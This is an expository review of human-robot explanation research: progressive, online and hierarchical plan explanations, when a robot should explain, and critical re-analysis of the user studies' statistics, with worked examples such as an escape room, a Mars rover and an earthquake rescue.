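The task takes place in a damaged nuclear plant, drawn as a maze. A person inside must get from a starting cell to the exit through one of several lettered gateway cells. Seven marked locations may have become dangerous. Someone outside knows which ones have, but can send only one fact at a time, such as "D is a danger zone". The researchers designed eight versions of the problem and used five to collect explanations. They recruited 35 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept the responses of 21. Participants played the person outside and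 decided what to send first, second and so on.

The researchers analyzed the chosen orders with inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program receives a reward for each step and looks for the behavior with the highest total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with observed behavior and infers the rewards that would make it a good choice. In the escape room, each step tells the person one fact and moves her from one model of the plant to another. The seven uncertain locations allow 2⁷, or 128, such models.

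The reward for moving from model M to model M′ is a weighted sum of features:

ρ(M, M′) = θ₁ψ₁(M, M′) + ... + θₖψₖ(M, M′).

The researchers chose the features ψ, which are measurements, and the program learns the weights θ. Four features describe where a location lies on the map relative to the locations already mentioned. The others describe how much the person's best plan changes. One of these, action distance, is the fraction of actions that two plans do not have in common. For example, the plans "take picture, send" and "calibrate, take picture, send" have two of their three distinct actions in common, so their action distance is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3.

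People don't all choose the same order, and one person may choose differently on another day. The method, called maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, allows for this by giving every order some probability:

P(order) = e^(total reward of the order) / (sum of the same expression over all orders).

If there were only two orders and one had a total reward 1 point higher, people would choose it about 73% of the time. The program adjusts the weights to make the orders participants chose as probable as possible. For a new problem, the robot searches for the order with the highest total reward.

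In an earlier scavenger-hunt test, 23 of 27 responses matched the method's order. This is evidence that the method can predict which order people prefer, but not that listeners understand that order better. A simple rule of thumb might have predicted the preference just as well. The conference version of *Order Matters* (Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues, 2021) omits the scavenger hunt.

In the escape room, action distance had the largest weight, 1.00. The four map features had weights between 0.75 and 0.87, and squared cost had a weight of −0.02. The conference version adds edit distance as a feature and reports 0.46 for it, 0.44 for action distance, 0.35 to 0.41 for the map features and 0.04 for cost. In both versions, the explainers' choices were almost unrelated to cost, the quantity that the rover tests were designed to keep smooth.

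The signs of the weights are puzzling because a progressive explanation should minimize the total distance between successive plans. The learning method treats ρ as a reward, so a positive weight on action distance means that people favored orders in which their listener's plan changed more. In the 2020 results, each of the first four facts in the learned order changed the plan, whereas early facts in the other orders sometimes did not. People may send the facts that matter to the plan first, which is a sensible way to explain something but differs from keeping every change small.

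Zakershahrak and colleagues concluded from the weights that mental effort is directly correlated with the cost of replanning. The weights can't establish this, because they reflect how explainers ordered the facts, not how hard listeners had to work. In the conference version, they drop that hypothesis and claim instead that the method can learn which order people prefer.

### The escape-room test

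A new group of participants played the person inside the plant, using the three remaining versions of the problem. They received the facts one at a time, either in the learned order, in a random order or in order of distance from the starting cell. They then had to give the best safe route to the exit. Participants had four minutes, and the researchers told them to get out as soon as they could. Afterwards they filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

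The researchers recruited 163 people and used 87 responses. The last column is the researchers' overall workload score, which leaves out the performance scale.

| Order | Correct plans | Mental demand | Temporal demand | Effort | Frustration | Overall workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned (progressive) | 26 of 27 (96%) | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.1 | 25.9 | 41.9 |
| Random | 41 of 48 (85%) | 63.1 | 62.0 | 59.0 | 34.0 | 52.5 |
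| By distance | 8 of 12 (67%) | 57.4 | 69.9 | 66.9 | 43.9 | 58.4 |

People who received the facts in the learned order made the fewest errors and gave the lowest workload ratings on every scale in the table. Their overall workload ratings were significantly lower than those for the random order (p = 0.037) and the distance order (p = 0.016).

The evidence on accuracy is weaker than the percentages suggest. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives p ≈ 0.25 for 26 of 27 against 41 of 48. If order made no difference, about a quarter of such experiments would still show a gap at least this unlikely. The same test gives p ≈ 0.02 for the learned order against the distance order, but this comparison depends on four mistakes among 12 people.

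Both comparisons are harder to interpret because the researchers dropped 76 of the 163 participants (47%) for failing a check question or taking more than four minutes. Some participants may have run out of time because the explanation was hard to follow. Dropping them removes the failures that a good order should prevent, and does so most often in the group with the worst order. The final groups of 27, 48 and 12 are also very uneven, and the conference paper does not give their starting sizes. If the 163 people had been split equally, about 27 would have been dropped from the learned-order group, 6 from the random group and 42 from the distance group. Losses that uneven could produce differences in accuracy and workload even if the order of the facts had no effect. A better analysis would count everyone who started and treat a timeout as a failure.

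The published overall workload scores don't match the plain averages of the four scales in the results table, although Zakershahrak and colleagues describe the overall score in the conference version as equally weighted. Those averages are 47.9 for the learned order, 54.5 for the random order and 59.5 for the distance order, which shrinks the gap between the first two from 10.5 points to 6.6. The published scores would be equal averages if they also included physical demand, which the table omits, with ratings of about 18, 44 and 54 respectively. Such large differences in physical demand would be strange for a task done at a screen, and they would account for half of the learned order's advantage over the random order. The researchers may instead have used each participant's own weights, as in NASA's standard procedure.

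Mental demand is the scale closest to what the method is meant to reduce. On this scale, the learned order was 6.9 points better than the random order but only 1.2 points better than the distance order. Most of its advantage over the distance order came from time pressure, effort and frustration.

The two versions also differ on what the third group received. The 2020 version describes an order based on Manhattan distance from the start (cells across plus cells up or down). The conference version describes a learned order that used only the map features, yet the label "Manhattan" and all the numbers are unchanged. Beating a learned order that lacked plan distances would suggest that plan distances help, whereas beating a simple distance rule would suggest only that the rule was bad. The random order led to more correct plans than the third order did, so the third order was a weak baseline.

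The escape room only partly tests a gap in computing power. Participants began with a gap in knowledge, since only the agent outside knew which locations were dangerous. But all three groups heard the facts they needed, so any real difference between them would come from how well people can combine facts under time pressure. That is a limit on inference, and the study measured it in people, which the rover simulations could not do. However, the problem was small, and most participants solved it even with the facts in random order. They also chose their own route rather than judging a plan that a robot had found through a search they could not do themselves.

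### Other ways to choose an order

A robot could also put the most informative fact first. Persiani and Hellström (2025), in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans*, studied a robot that describes its plan to someone who doesn't know its goal. Robots usually describe their actions in the order they will perform them. Many early actions, such as driving into a corridor, fit almost any goal, so the listener learns little from them.

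The method scores an action by how much hearing about it raises the probability that the listener assigns to the robot's true plan. Suppose the listener considers four plans equally likely. An action that appears in all four doesn't change their probabilities, while one that appears only in the true plan raises that plan's probability from a quarter to 1, a gain of 2 bits of information. The robot mentions the actions with the highest gain first. In one warehouse problem, its first three messages said that it would grab a red circle, grab a blue cube and leave by the bottom door. If it had followed the order of the plan, its first three messages would have been about driving to the central corridor, reaching the doors and entering a warehouse.

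Ten participants worked through 12 such problems and guessed the robot's goal after each message, choosing from three goals or answering that they didn't know. With the informative order, they reached a hit rate of 0.85 after hearing a fifth of the plan, or about two actions. They needed half the plan to reach that rate when the robot described its actions from last to first, and almost the whole plan when it described them from first to last. On average, people first answered correctly at an earlier step with the informative order than with either alternative (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014).

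The study was small, didn't measure workload, and tested only a knowledge gap, since participants could see the rooms and objects and lacked only the robot's goal. But it shows that the best order depends on what the listener needs. A supervisor who has to react quickly may want the most decisive fact first, even if it overturns her plan. The squared measures of 2019 could instead favor a series of small corrections that prepares her for the same conclusion. For Amy and Monica, the informative rule would put the holiday first, because only the holiday rules out the outlet, while the cost measures rate four orders as equally good.

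The best order may also differ between listeners. Munduku and Negre (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested this with recommendations for films, exhibitions and other leisure activities. Each of the 122 participants had earlier written about four unrelated offers, such as a mobile-phone plan. A program used these texts to estimate how prominently each person mentioned six kinds of information, including price, travel and availability. It then arranged six sentences about a new recommendation to match, without changing their wording.

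Participants read at their own pace and answered two questions after the text had disappeared. They got 86.5% right when the order followed their own earlier texts, 66.0% when it followed another participant's and 63.9% when it followed the average of all the others. They got 73.0% right when a language model that had their profile chose the order for each recommendation. The order did not reliably affect whether people accepted the recommendation.

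A gain of 20 percentage points from rearranging six short sentences is surprisingly large, and other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone builds on it. The questions partly tested memory, and participants did not have to follow a plan. Still, the result casts doubt on the method in *Order Matters*, which learned a single set of weights from 21 explainers and applied it to every listener. In the experiment by Munduku and Negre, an order based on the average person did no better than one based on a stranger. If the same is true of robot plans, the robot would need some record of how its partner thinks about the task to choose a good order for her.

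## Spreading an explanation over the task: the Mars rover experiment

A progressive explanation is still given in full before the robot starts work, so the person has to remember each fact until the action it explains, which may come many minutes later. *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* (Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues, 2019) proposed an alternative called online explanation. The robot splits its explanation into parts and gives each part during the task, shortly before the person needs it.

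In their example, Mark has run out of coffee beans, he has an early meeting and a presentation near lunchtime, and his car has broken down. His voice assistant mentions the beans when it suggests instant coffee, the meeting when it suggests a light breakfast, the presentation when it suggests packing a lunch, and the car when it is time to call a taxi, rather than telling him everything when he wakes up.

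### Finding the surprising actions

The method compares the robot's plan with the plan the person expects and finds the first action where they differ. Just before that action, the robot gives the facts that would make her expect it. It then works out what plan she now expects and repeats the process until the two plans agree.

Suppose a supervisor asks a rover for a soil sample, a rock sample and a picture, in that order, and then for the results. She doesn't know that the rover needs an empty store for each new sample, or that a picture requires a valid calibration. She therefore expects four actions, but the rover needs six.

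| Rover's next action | What the supervisor expects | Message before the action |
|---|---|---|
| Sample soil | Sample soil | None |
| Empty the store | Sample rock | The store must be empty before each new sample |
| Sample rock | Sample rock | None |
| Calibrate the camera | Take the picture | A picture requires a valid calibration |
| Take the picture | Take the picture | None |
| Send the results | Send the results | None |

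A minimally complete explanation would contain the same two facts, but the supervisor would hear both at the start and have to remember the second one through three unrelated actions.

### Three assumptions about the person

Zakershahrak and colleagues developed three variants of the method, which differ in what the person must find unsurprising.

- **Match the whole plan so far.** After each message, the plan she expects must agree with the robot's from the first action to the current one. This suits a person who remembers what the robot has done and may reconsider it.
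- **Match only the next action.** The robot ignores what she now thinks of its earlier actions. This suits a person who is too busy to look back.
- **Match some optimal plan so far.** The robot's actions must fit the beginning of at least one plan that is optimal in her model. She may look back, but she accepts any action that belongs to an equally good plan.

Perfect memory and no memory are the two extremes, and the paper suggests that something in between may work best.

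### When a later fact undoes an earlier one

A message can make the rover's next action seem reasonable but an earlier one look like a mistake. Suppose the rover can reach a rock through a valley or over a ridge. The supervisor thinks the valley costs 4 and the ridge 5. She doesn't know three facts: soft sand adds 2 to the cost of the valley, boulders add another 5, and a stop to recharge adds 3 to the cost of the ridge. The ridge therefore has the lower cost, 8 compared with 11 for the valley.

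| Facts the supervisor has heard | Valley | Ridge | Route she expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 5 | Valley |
| Sand | 6 | 5 | Ridge |
| Sand, recharging | 6 | 8 | Valley |
| Boulders | 9 | 5 | Ridge |
| Boulders, recharging | 9 | 8 | Ridge |

Either the sand or the boulders would justify setting off over the ridge. But if the rover mentions only the sand, its later message about recharging will make the supervisor think the rover should have taken the valley. The rover would then have to bring up the boulders to defend a decision it made much earlier.

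To prevent this, the method searches backward from the robot's model, where the plan is optimal. It removes as many of the missing facts as it can, as long as the person would still expect the robot's actions so far no matter which of the removed facts she learned later. The facts it cannot remove make up the message. In the example, it can remove the sand and the recharging but not the boulders, so the rover explains the boulders first. It explains the recharging when it stops on the ridge and never needs to mention the sand. The minimally monotonic explanation gives a similar guarantee for a whole plan.

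The backward search is slow, so the researchers approximated it for the first variant. The approximation starts from the human model and picks the smallest message that works at that point. If a later message undoes an earlier one, the search goes back and tries another choice. The robot must therefore work out all its messages before it starts the task, although it delivers them during the task. If the rover found an unexpected obstacle halfway along the ridge, it would have to plan the remaining messages again.

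### Testing for equally good plans

The first two variants assume that the person has a single optimal plan in mind. But the rover in the sampling example could calibrate its camera before taking the soil sample, and the plan would still cost 6. A supervisor who knew all the facts might expect the rover to calibrate later. The first variant would then find a difference at the first action, even though she already knows everything the rover could tell her.

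The third variant avoids this by solving two planning problems in the human model. The first gives the cost of an optimal plan, and the second gives the lowest cost of any plan that begins with the robot's actions so far. If the costs are equal, at least one optimal plan begins that way and the robot can stay silent. When the supervisor knows all the facts, both costs are 6. If she didn't know about calibration, an optimal plan would cost 5 in her model and the best plan starting with a calibration would cost 6, so the rover would have to explain.

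The method links the robot's actions in a chain to make the planner start with them. Each action produces an artificial fact that the next one requires. The planner could still leave those actions out, so every other action must also wait until the chain is complete. The paper's description omits this requirement.

A planner can run this test with little computation, but it is demanding for a person. To accept an early calibration, she has to see that its timing doesn't change the plan's cost, which is easy with six actions and much harder with thirty. Like the earlier methods, all three variants treat the human partner as a perfect planner.

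### Results on standard problems

Zakershahrak and colleagues compared the variants against minimally complete explanations on five rover problems and five problems about a robot bartender. They created the human models by removing facts from the robot's model. The table gives averages for each set, with the rover result first.

| Method | Facts in total | Facts per message | Seconds to compute |
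|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan so far | 5.0; 5.0 | 1.6; 1.3 | 31; 47 |
| Next action only | 7.6; 5.0 | 1.3; 1.1 | 57; 53 |
| Some optimal plan so far | 3.2; 3.0 | 1.2; 1.2 | 25; 15 |
| Everything first | 4.6; 5.0 | 4.6; 5.0 | 189; 79 |

The online messages were short, with between one and two facts each. They were usually faster to compute, because each fact the robot gives leaves fewer to consider in later searches, but on one bartender problem the first two variants took longer than the baseline.

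Matching only the next action took the most facts on the rover problems, although it is the weakest requirement, probably because choosing the smallest message for each action can make the whole explanation longer. A rover that mentions only the sand because that is enough for now may have to mention the boulders later anyway.

The third variant used fewer facts than the supposedly minimal baseline explanations on all ten problems, which should be impossible. When the variant finishes, the robot's plan is optimal in the human model, so the explanation is complete and cannot use fewer facts than a minimally complete one. The baseline explanations therefore cannot have been minimal. The program that produced them apparently kept adding facts until the planner returned exactly the robot's plan, although any equally good plan would have been enough.

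The person may also accept each step as it comes and still finish with a poor idea of the whole plan. The researchers ran a planner on the final human model and measured how far the resulting plan differed from the robot's, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the variant that matches only the next action, the distance was 0.07 to 0.40 on the rover problems and 0.84 to 1.00 on the bartender problems.

### The experiment with people

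Zakershahrak and colleagues tested the method on 150 participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, 30 for each of five conditions. Participants supervised a simulated Mars rover as it analyzed soil and rock samples, took pictures and sent the results to a lander. They watched animations of 30 actions and marked each action as questionable or not. The researchers had inserted two random actions that did not belong in the plan.

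The introduction deliberately did not mention that the rover has limited storage and memory, that its camera needs calibration, or that the camera must be calibrated for the particular target. Participants learned these facts from plain English messages. They had 30 minutes and also had to solve three spatial puzzles, which competed for their attention. Afterwards they filled in the NASA-TLX workload questionnaire.

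Three groups received online explanations, with a different variant for each group. A fourth received a minimally complete explanation before the rover started. A fifth received the same facts one at a time, at random points spread evenly over the plan. The researchers kept 94 responses.

| Condition | People kept | Facts told | Accuracy | Actions questioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole plan so far | 20 | 6 | 0.858 | 5.3 |
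| Next action only | 18 | 5 | 0.852 | 5.3 |
| Some optimal plan so far | 18 | 3 | 0.872 | 4.9 |
| Everything first | 19 | 5 | 0.804 | 7.3 |
| Random split | 19 | 5 | 0.746 | 8.8 |

Participants given online explanations were more accurate and questioned fewer actions than those in the other two groups (p < 0.001 for both). They also reported a lower workload overall (p = 0.0068). The puzzles could have provided a second measure of workload, since people with spare attention should solve more of them, but the paper gives no puzzle scores.

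The random split is the most useful comparison in the study. If short messages were enough to help, this group should have done better than the group that heard everything first, but it did significantly worse on both measures (p = 0.043 and p = 0.028). The benefit of online explanation therefore seems to come from giving each fact at the right moment. But random timing is a weak baseline, because some facts arrive after the action they explain. A person who sees the rover calibrate its camera and learns the reason ten actions later will naturally question the calibration. A harder test would present the facts at random times, but each no later than the action it explains.

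The timing of the messages may also have given the online groups a hint. Each message came just before the action it justified, so participants could have learned to accept any action that followed a message without thinking about the message's content. To rule this out, the rover would sometimes have to give a plausible explanation for a wrong action.

The three variants did not differ significantly, and they are hard to compare because their participants heard six, five and three facts respectively. The paper suggests that message size mattered most, since the online messages averaged 1.0 to 1.5 facts. But the random messages contained one fact each, and that group did worst. The third variant's slight lead could come from its better rule or from participants having fewer facts to remember. The number of facts also complicates the comparison with the group that heard everything first, which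 received five although the third variant's result suggests that three would have been enough.

### Fewer questions and more trust

Zakershahrak and colleagues interpret the lower number of questions as a sign of greater trust in the robot. Questioning fewer sound actions is an improvement, but a supervisor who approves everything also asks few questions, so people's responses to the two wrong actions matter most. The researchers dropped 56 people (37%) as invalid because they had failed to identify these two random actions. Those people may have been careless or relied too much on the rover, so excluding them removed the clearest potential cases of overreliance.

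The paper doesn't make clear whether the study excluded everyone who missed either wrong action or only those who missed both. The published averages suggest it excluded only those who missed both. If every remaining participant had found both, each person's errors would equal the number of actions they questioned minus two. For the group that heard everything first, this would give about 5.3 errors in 30 judgments and an accuracy of 0.825, but the reported accuracy is 0.804. The reported accuracy fits if the 19 people in that group approved 6 of the 38 wrong actions they saw. The same calculation gives a whole number of approved wrong actions for every group.

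| Condition | Wrong actions approved | Sound actions questioned per person, out of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole plan so far | 10 of 40 (25%) | 3.8 |
| Next action only | 10 of 36 (28%) | 3.9 |
| Some optimal plan so far | 8 of 36 (22%) | 3.4 |
| Everything first | 6 of 38 (16%) | 5.6 |
| Random split | 8 of 38 (21%) | 7.2 |

Online explanations reduced the number of needless questions but did not help the remaining participants catch more of the rover's mistakes. The three online groups together approved 25% of the wrong actions, compared with 18% for the other two groups, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

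Between 10 and 12 participants were dropped from each group, so uneven losses probably don't explain the gains in accuracy. But if all of them approved both wrong actions, the full groups approved between 47% and 57% of the wrong actions, which is not much oversight, even if participants found the explanations easy.

The experiment mainly tested a gap in knowledge, which the researchers created by leaving facts out of the introduction. It is also relevant to inference under load, because the puzzles limited how much attention participants could give to combining those facts. But each inference was short, and participants did not have to judge whether the whole plan was the best of thousands.

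### Timing messages to surprise

A later study with drones held the number of messages constant, which makes it a cleaner test of timing. In *Autonomous Justification for Enabling Explainable Decision Support in Human-Robot Teaming*, Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues used a game in which a player digs for treasure in a maze while drones search from above and recommend a route. New sensor readings can suddenly change the recommendation. The system assumes the player still expects the last route she was given, so it doesn't need to treat her as a perfect planner.

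The system sends an explanation when its estimated value V exceeds its cost C. The value depends on two kinds of mismatch:

V = max(αD, βT, γD + κT).

D is the difference between the reward the player expects from the old route and the reward the system predicts for the new one. T measures how much the routes differ on the map, with differences near the player counting more. The designers set the weights α, β, γ and κ and the cost C for each task. C represents the effort of reading the message and the interruption to the player's work.

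Ten graduate students in robotics and human-computer interaction watched recordings of three games, each 21 turns long. At each pause, they rated from 1 to 5 how useful an explanation would be.

| Timing | Explanations | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Every turn | 21 | 2.34 |
| Every four turns | 5 | 2.74 |
| When expectations differ | 5 | 4.16 |

Reducing the number of explanations from 21 to 5 raised the rating by 0.4, and giving the same five at the right moments raised it by another 1.4. But there were few raters, and they only watched the game, so their opinions don't show that players would make better decisions. A larger experiment with 91 players could not test timing, because every group that received explanations got them at moments of mismatch.

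*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (2025) also supports using surprise as a signal of when to explain. People considered scenes in which a robot helps clean a kitchen, and the more an action surprised them, the more they wanted an explanation. They preferred concise explanations that gave the robot's intention and the relevant circumstances.

A robot can also look for signs of misunderstanding in its partner's actions. *Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Gao, Gong and colleagues, 2020) describes a cooking game in which a person and a robot make salads together. The robot estimates which plan the person is following by comparing her movements with those each possible plan would produce. If the probability that she shares its plan falls below a threshold, the robot tells her its current goal and what it expects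 her to do. For example, it may ask for a plate when she reaches for more lettuce. If she carries on with the lettuce, the robot changes its plan to fit hers.

In a user study, these explanations improved the team's performance and people's opinion of the robot. Online explanation relies on a model of the human that the robot has before the task begins, whereas the cooking robot can notice that its partner has already understood and say nothing. But the cooking robot can only detect a misunderstanding that shows in its partner's actions, and a supervisor who silently watches a rover gives the robot much less evidence.

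One small study found no clear benefit from explaining only surprises. Nair, Rossi and Rossi, in *Impact of Explanations on Transparency in HRI*, showed people videos of robots handling clothes, with explanations either for every action or only at unexpected moments. Short explanations scored higher when given for every action (7.19 out of 8, against 5.95), while detailed ones scored higher when given only at unexpected moments (6.73, against 5.75). None of the differences was statistically significant, but with only 58 people across five conditions, the study could have missed a real effect.

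### How early to explain

Online explanation places a message just before the surprising action. Evidence from robot failures suggests that people prefer to hear about a problem early. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that failed to put a screw into a kit of gearbox parts. In some videos, the robot noticed a problem in advance, such as an empty bin, and explained that it could not finish. In others, it tried, failed and then named the action that had gone wrong. Participants rated the timing of the early explanations at 5.5 out of 7 and the late ones at 4.4, and they trusted the robot more when it explained early.

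Unlike the late explanations, the early ones also gave the cause of the failure, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of timing from that of content. A third version of the robot spoke at the same point as the one that explained after failing, but said only that it could not complete its task. Participants rated its timing significantly lower, at 3.8, so people's ratings of timing evidently depend partly on what they hear.

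A message can also come too late for the person to use it. In *Timing Matters*, Bairy, Hajnorouzi and colleagues tested 17 people in a game where a brief cue told them which color of coin to collect. The players took an average of 2.58 seconds to act on the cue. The game involved no robot, and a cue about a color is much simpler than a reason for a plan. A supervisor who must decide whether to stop a rover will probably need longer, so "just before the action" should mean at least several seconds before.

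If the person has her own work to plan, she may need minutes or hours of notice. Mark would probably want to hear about his broken car as soon as he wakes up, because a taxi takes time to arrive. A robot using online explanation considers when its next action would puzzle its partner, but not how long she needs to prepare for it. Splitting one explanation into six messages also interrupts her six times, though it gives her less to remember at once. In *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, Mannem, Macke and colleagues measured how much a person's performance drops when a robot interrupts her to ask about her task.

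Explaining actions in the order of the plan can also be a slow way to reveal the robot's goal. Besides their warehouse study of informative communication, Persiani and Hellström ran simulations in six standard planning domains with a listener who didn't know the goal. Describing actions in plan order reduced the listener's uncertainty more slowly than describing them from last to first, because the final actions usually reveal the goal. Online explanation has to follow the order of the plan, since the robot's actions determine when it speaks. This was less of a problem in the Mars experiment, where participants knew the mission from the start. A robot whose partner doesn't know its goal would probably do better to state the goal first and leave the details until she needs them.

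## Choosing the level of detail: the earthquake-rescue and abstraction experiments

Even a well-timed message can contain more detail than the person needs. A robot can simplify an explanation by abstraction, which means grouping or omitting details. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama (2020), in *Are We On The Same Page?*, tested this in a simulated rescue. An earthquake has damaged an office building, and a robot explains to a person inside how her way out has changed. A power cut has activated the PIN lock on one door and stopped the elevator. The robot could report the lock and the elevator separately, or tell her that the power is out and let her work out the rest.

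Ten things in the building may have changed, which gives 2^10, or 1,024, possible combinations. The researchers sorted the changes into five groups, which they call intents. If the robot only decides which groups to explain, it has 2^5, or 32, combinations to consider. This mainly helps the robot's search, because the person never goes through the combinations herself. She benefits by having fewer statements to remember.

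A more abstract explanation leaves the listener more to infer. "The power is out" is a good explanation for someone who knows that the door has an electronic lock, but a visitor who doesn't know this will still walk to the door. Abstraction therefore suits a person who has little time to listen but knows the setting well, and it can make things harder for someone who already struggles to work out what follows from a fact.

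### General statements first

The method uses an idea from reinforcement learning called an option, a series of small steps that the program treats as a single choice. For a driver, "go to the airport" is an option made up of many turns. Here, an option is a group of related facts, and choosing it changes several facts in the human model at once. The designers supply the groups, so the robot doesn't have to discover that the lock and the elevator share a cause.

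The program learns a value Q(s, o) for giving explanation o when the person's model is s. It uses a standard rule called SARSA:

Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[r + γQ(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)].

Here r is the reward for the step, s′ is the person's model afterwards, and o′ is the explanation the program chooses next. The learning rate α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, reduces the value of later rewards. Since the program receives its reward only on reaching a goal, it learns to choose short explanations. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 has an initial value of 0.9³, or about 0.73, if the explanation succeeds at the fourth statement, but only about 0.43 if it succeeds at the ninth.

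The robot starts with the general statement and adds detail only while its plan would still surprise its partner. A planner checks this by testing whether the human model now leads to the robot's plan. Because one option updates every fact in its group, the method assumes that a person who hears about the power cut also thinks of the lock and the elevator. Like the earlier methods, it treats the person as a perfect planner, and it now also assumes that they draw the inferences the robot leaves unsaid.

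### The earthquake experiment

Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama recruited 68 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to play the trapped person. Participants had a map that marked all possible changes. After each message, they gave the next action in the plan, wrote down what they thought the robot intended, and then judged whether it was behaving as they expected. The researchers had inserted some random actions, so 3 of the 36 actions deserved to be questioned. They removed anyone who failed a check question or took more than four minutes, which left 54 responses over ten scenarios. They compared the hierarchical method with online explanation, which spreads the facts over the task, and progressive explanation, which puts them in an easier order.

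| | Hierarchical | Online | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.944 | 0.866 | 0.775 |
| Actions questioned (3 were wrong) | 3.2 | 4.7 | 7.2 |
| Statements per explanation | 4.3 | 9.3 | 9.0 |
| Seconds to compute | 25 | 43 | 36 |

The hierarchical explanations were less than half as long as the others and did better on every measure. Participants also rated their mental and temporal demand lowest with these explanations. Zakershahrak and Ghodratnama report statistically significant differences in workload, but they show the ratings only in charts.

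The accuracy figures are hard to interpret. The researchers explain 94.4% as 51 matches out of 54 responses, but they kept only 54 responses across all three methods. If all 54 belonged to the hierarchical method, none would be left for the other two. If every participant had tried all three methods, accuracies of 0.866 and 0.775 would correspond to 46.8 and 41.9 people, which are not whole numbers. The researchers don't report the size of each group. They also describe accuracy both as the agreement of people's responses with the method and as the accuracy of the plan.

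Accuracy may instead mean the share of the 36 actions that participants judged correctly, as it does in the Mars rover experiment. In that case, the numbers of questioned actions imply that participants missed on average 0.9 of the 3 wrong actions with hierarchical explanations, 1.6 with online ones and 2.0 with progressive ones. This is only a reconstruction, but it shows why an average of 3.2 questioned actions is weak evidence that participants found the 3 wrong ones, since they could have questioned correct actions instead.

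The experiment also changed several things at once, since the hierarchical explanations were shorter, used more general words and followed a different order. Testing whether meaningful groups help would require a comparison with equally short explanations that group the facts arbitrarily. The map probably made the general statements easier to use too, because participants could look up which doors and exits might be affected. Like the escape-room test, the study doesn't separate participants' limited ability to draw inferences from their lack of knowledge.

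### Answering the plan a person has in mind

The earthquake robot chooses its starting point without asking what puzzles its partner. Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018) start from the person's suggestion in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*. In their example, a rover on Mars returns to base before driving to a lookout point to observe a sandstorm, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the lookout. The rover could answer that it needs a new battery pack to watch the storm for 30 minutes without a break. For its lead designer, "I am carrying battery-pack #00920" would be enough, because she knows which packs run out too soon.

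The method assumes that the person's picture of the task is correct but lacks some details. The robot makes simpler versions of its own model by removing facts, such as whether the battery is above 75% or whether the sample store is full. Four removable facts allow up to 16 versions, from the full model to one that omits all four. The robot doesn't know which version matches the person's picture, but her question gives it a clue. If she suggests driving directly to a rock and taking a sample, her picture must leave out the requirement that the battery be above 75% for sampling.

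The robot then looks for the smallest set of details that makes her suggested plan fail once they are restored. It tests them on the simplest versions that fit her question, because an explanation that works there will also work for someone who knows more. In the sampling example, it explains the battery requirement and leaves out storage.

If she suggests several plans, finding the smallest set is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on all large cases. A greedy method repeatedly picks the detail with the lowest cost per remaining plan it rules out. Sreedharan and colleagues state that the total cost is at most ln k times the minimum, where k is the largest number of plans that one detail can rule out. That can't be right when k is 1, because ln 1 is 0. The standard guarantee for this kind of problem replaces ln k with 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/k, which is about 2.1 when k is 4.

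In tests on standard planning problems, the greedy method came much closer to the minimum than this guarantee requires. The table gives the average number of changes to the human model when the robot had to rule out four alternative plans.

| Problem set | Restore every detail | Smallest explanation | Greedy explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 192.8 | 10.9 | 11.4 |
| Robot bartender | 90.7 | 17.2 | 18.5 |
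| Woodworking | 154.0 | 28.6 | 30.4 |
| Satellite | 62.7 | 43.3 | 43.9 |
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | 220.7 | 136.4 | 141.9 |

On the rover problems, the greedy search took 49 seconds instead of 204. The smallest rover explanation contained about 6% of the possible changes, while the smallest Sokoban explanation contained 62%. Counting changes overstates how much a person would have to hear, because the Sokoban explanations restored only about two facts on average, and each fact appeared in many action descriptions.

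Sreedharan and colleagues don't need to assume that the operator is a perfect planner, because she only has to see why her own suggestion fails. But the 2018 method can reject only plans that don't work. In the survey of ten sites, the supervisor's route would be a few kilometers too long but would still work, and restoring more detail would not make it fail.

The researchers also demonstrated the method on a Fetch robot that puts away groceries. The robot asks a person to place a jar of sugar on a high shelf. When a novice asks why the robot doesn't finish the job itself, it can answer that it can't reach the shelf. If an expert suggests that it hold the jar lower down, the robot explains that its gripper would hit the table, and it can show the collision in a simulation. The researchers did not test whether either answer helps its intended audience.

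### Abstraction, specificity and verbosity

A short explanation isn't always abstract. In *Towards a Theory of Explanations for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sridharan and Meadows distinguish three choices a robot makes when it describes what it did.

| Choice | Less detail | More detail |
|---|---|---|
| Abstraction: the units of the description | Rooms and cups | Parts of rooms, cup handles and cup bases |
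| Specificity: the considerations it covers | One corridor is less crowded | Crowding, battery level, safety and the robot's objectives |
| Verbosity: how fully it covers them | The last action and how it achieves the goal | Every action with its preconditions and effects |

A robot that delivers books, for example, may report that it moved to the study and picked up a large robotics book. If the person asks for more detail, it names the part of the study it moved to and adds that it held the book by its spine. The robot adjusts the level of detail when her request includes a cue such as "briefly" or "more detailed", and otherwise keeps its previous settings. She can therefore correct a bad choice of detail if she notices it and has time to ask.

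In a baking example, the robot first describes its equipment in phrases such as "the red large mixing bowl". When asked to be concise, it switches to labels such as "mixing_bowl1". This shortens the text, but a person in the kitchen then has to work out which bowl the label refers to. When asked again, the robot combines several pouring steps into one sentence that lists the ingredients it mixed, which probably saves the person more effort.

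Sridharan and Meadows ran 10,000 simulated trials and reported that the robot gave a reasonably accurate description in every one, meaning that it included most of the objects and attributes in a reference description. The trials show that a robot can quickly produce descriptions at several levels of detail. The researchers left the question of which level people understand best to future studies.

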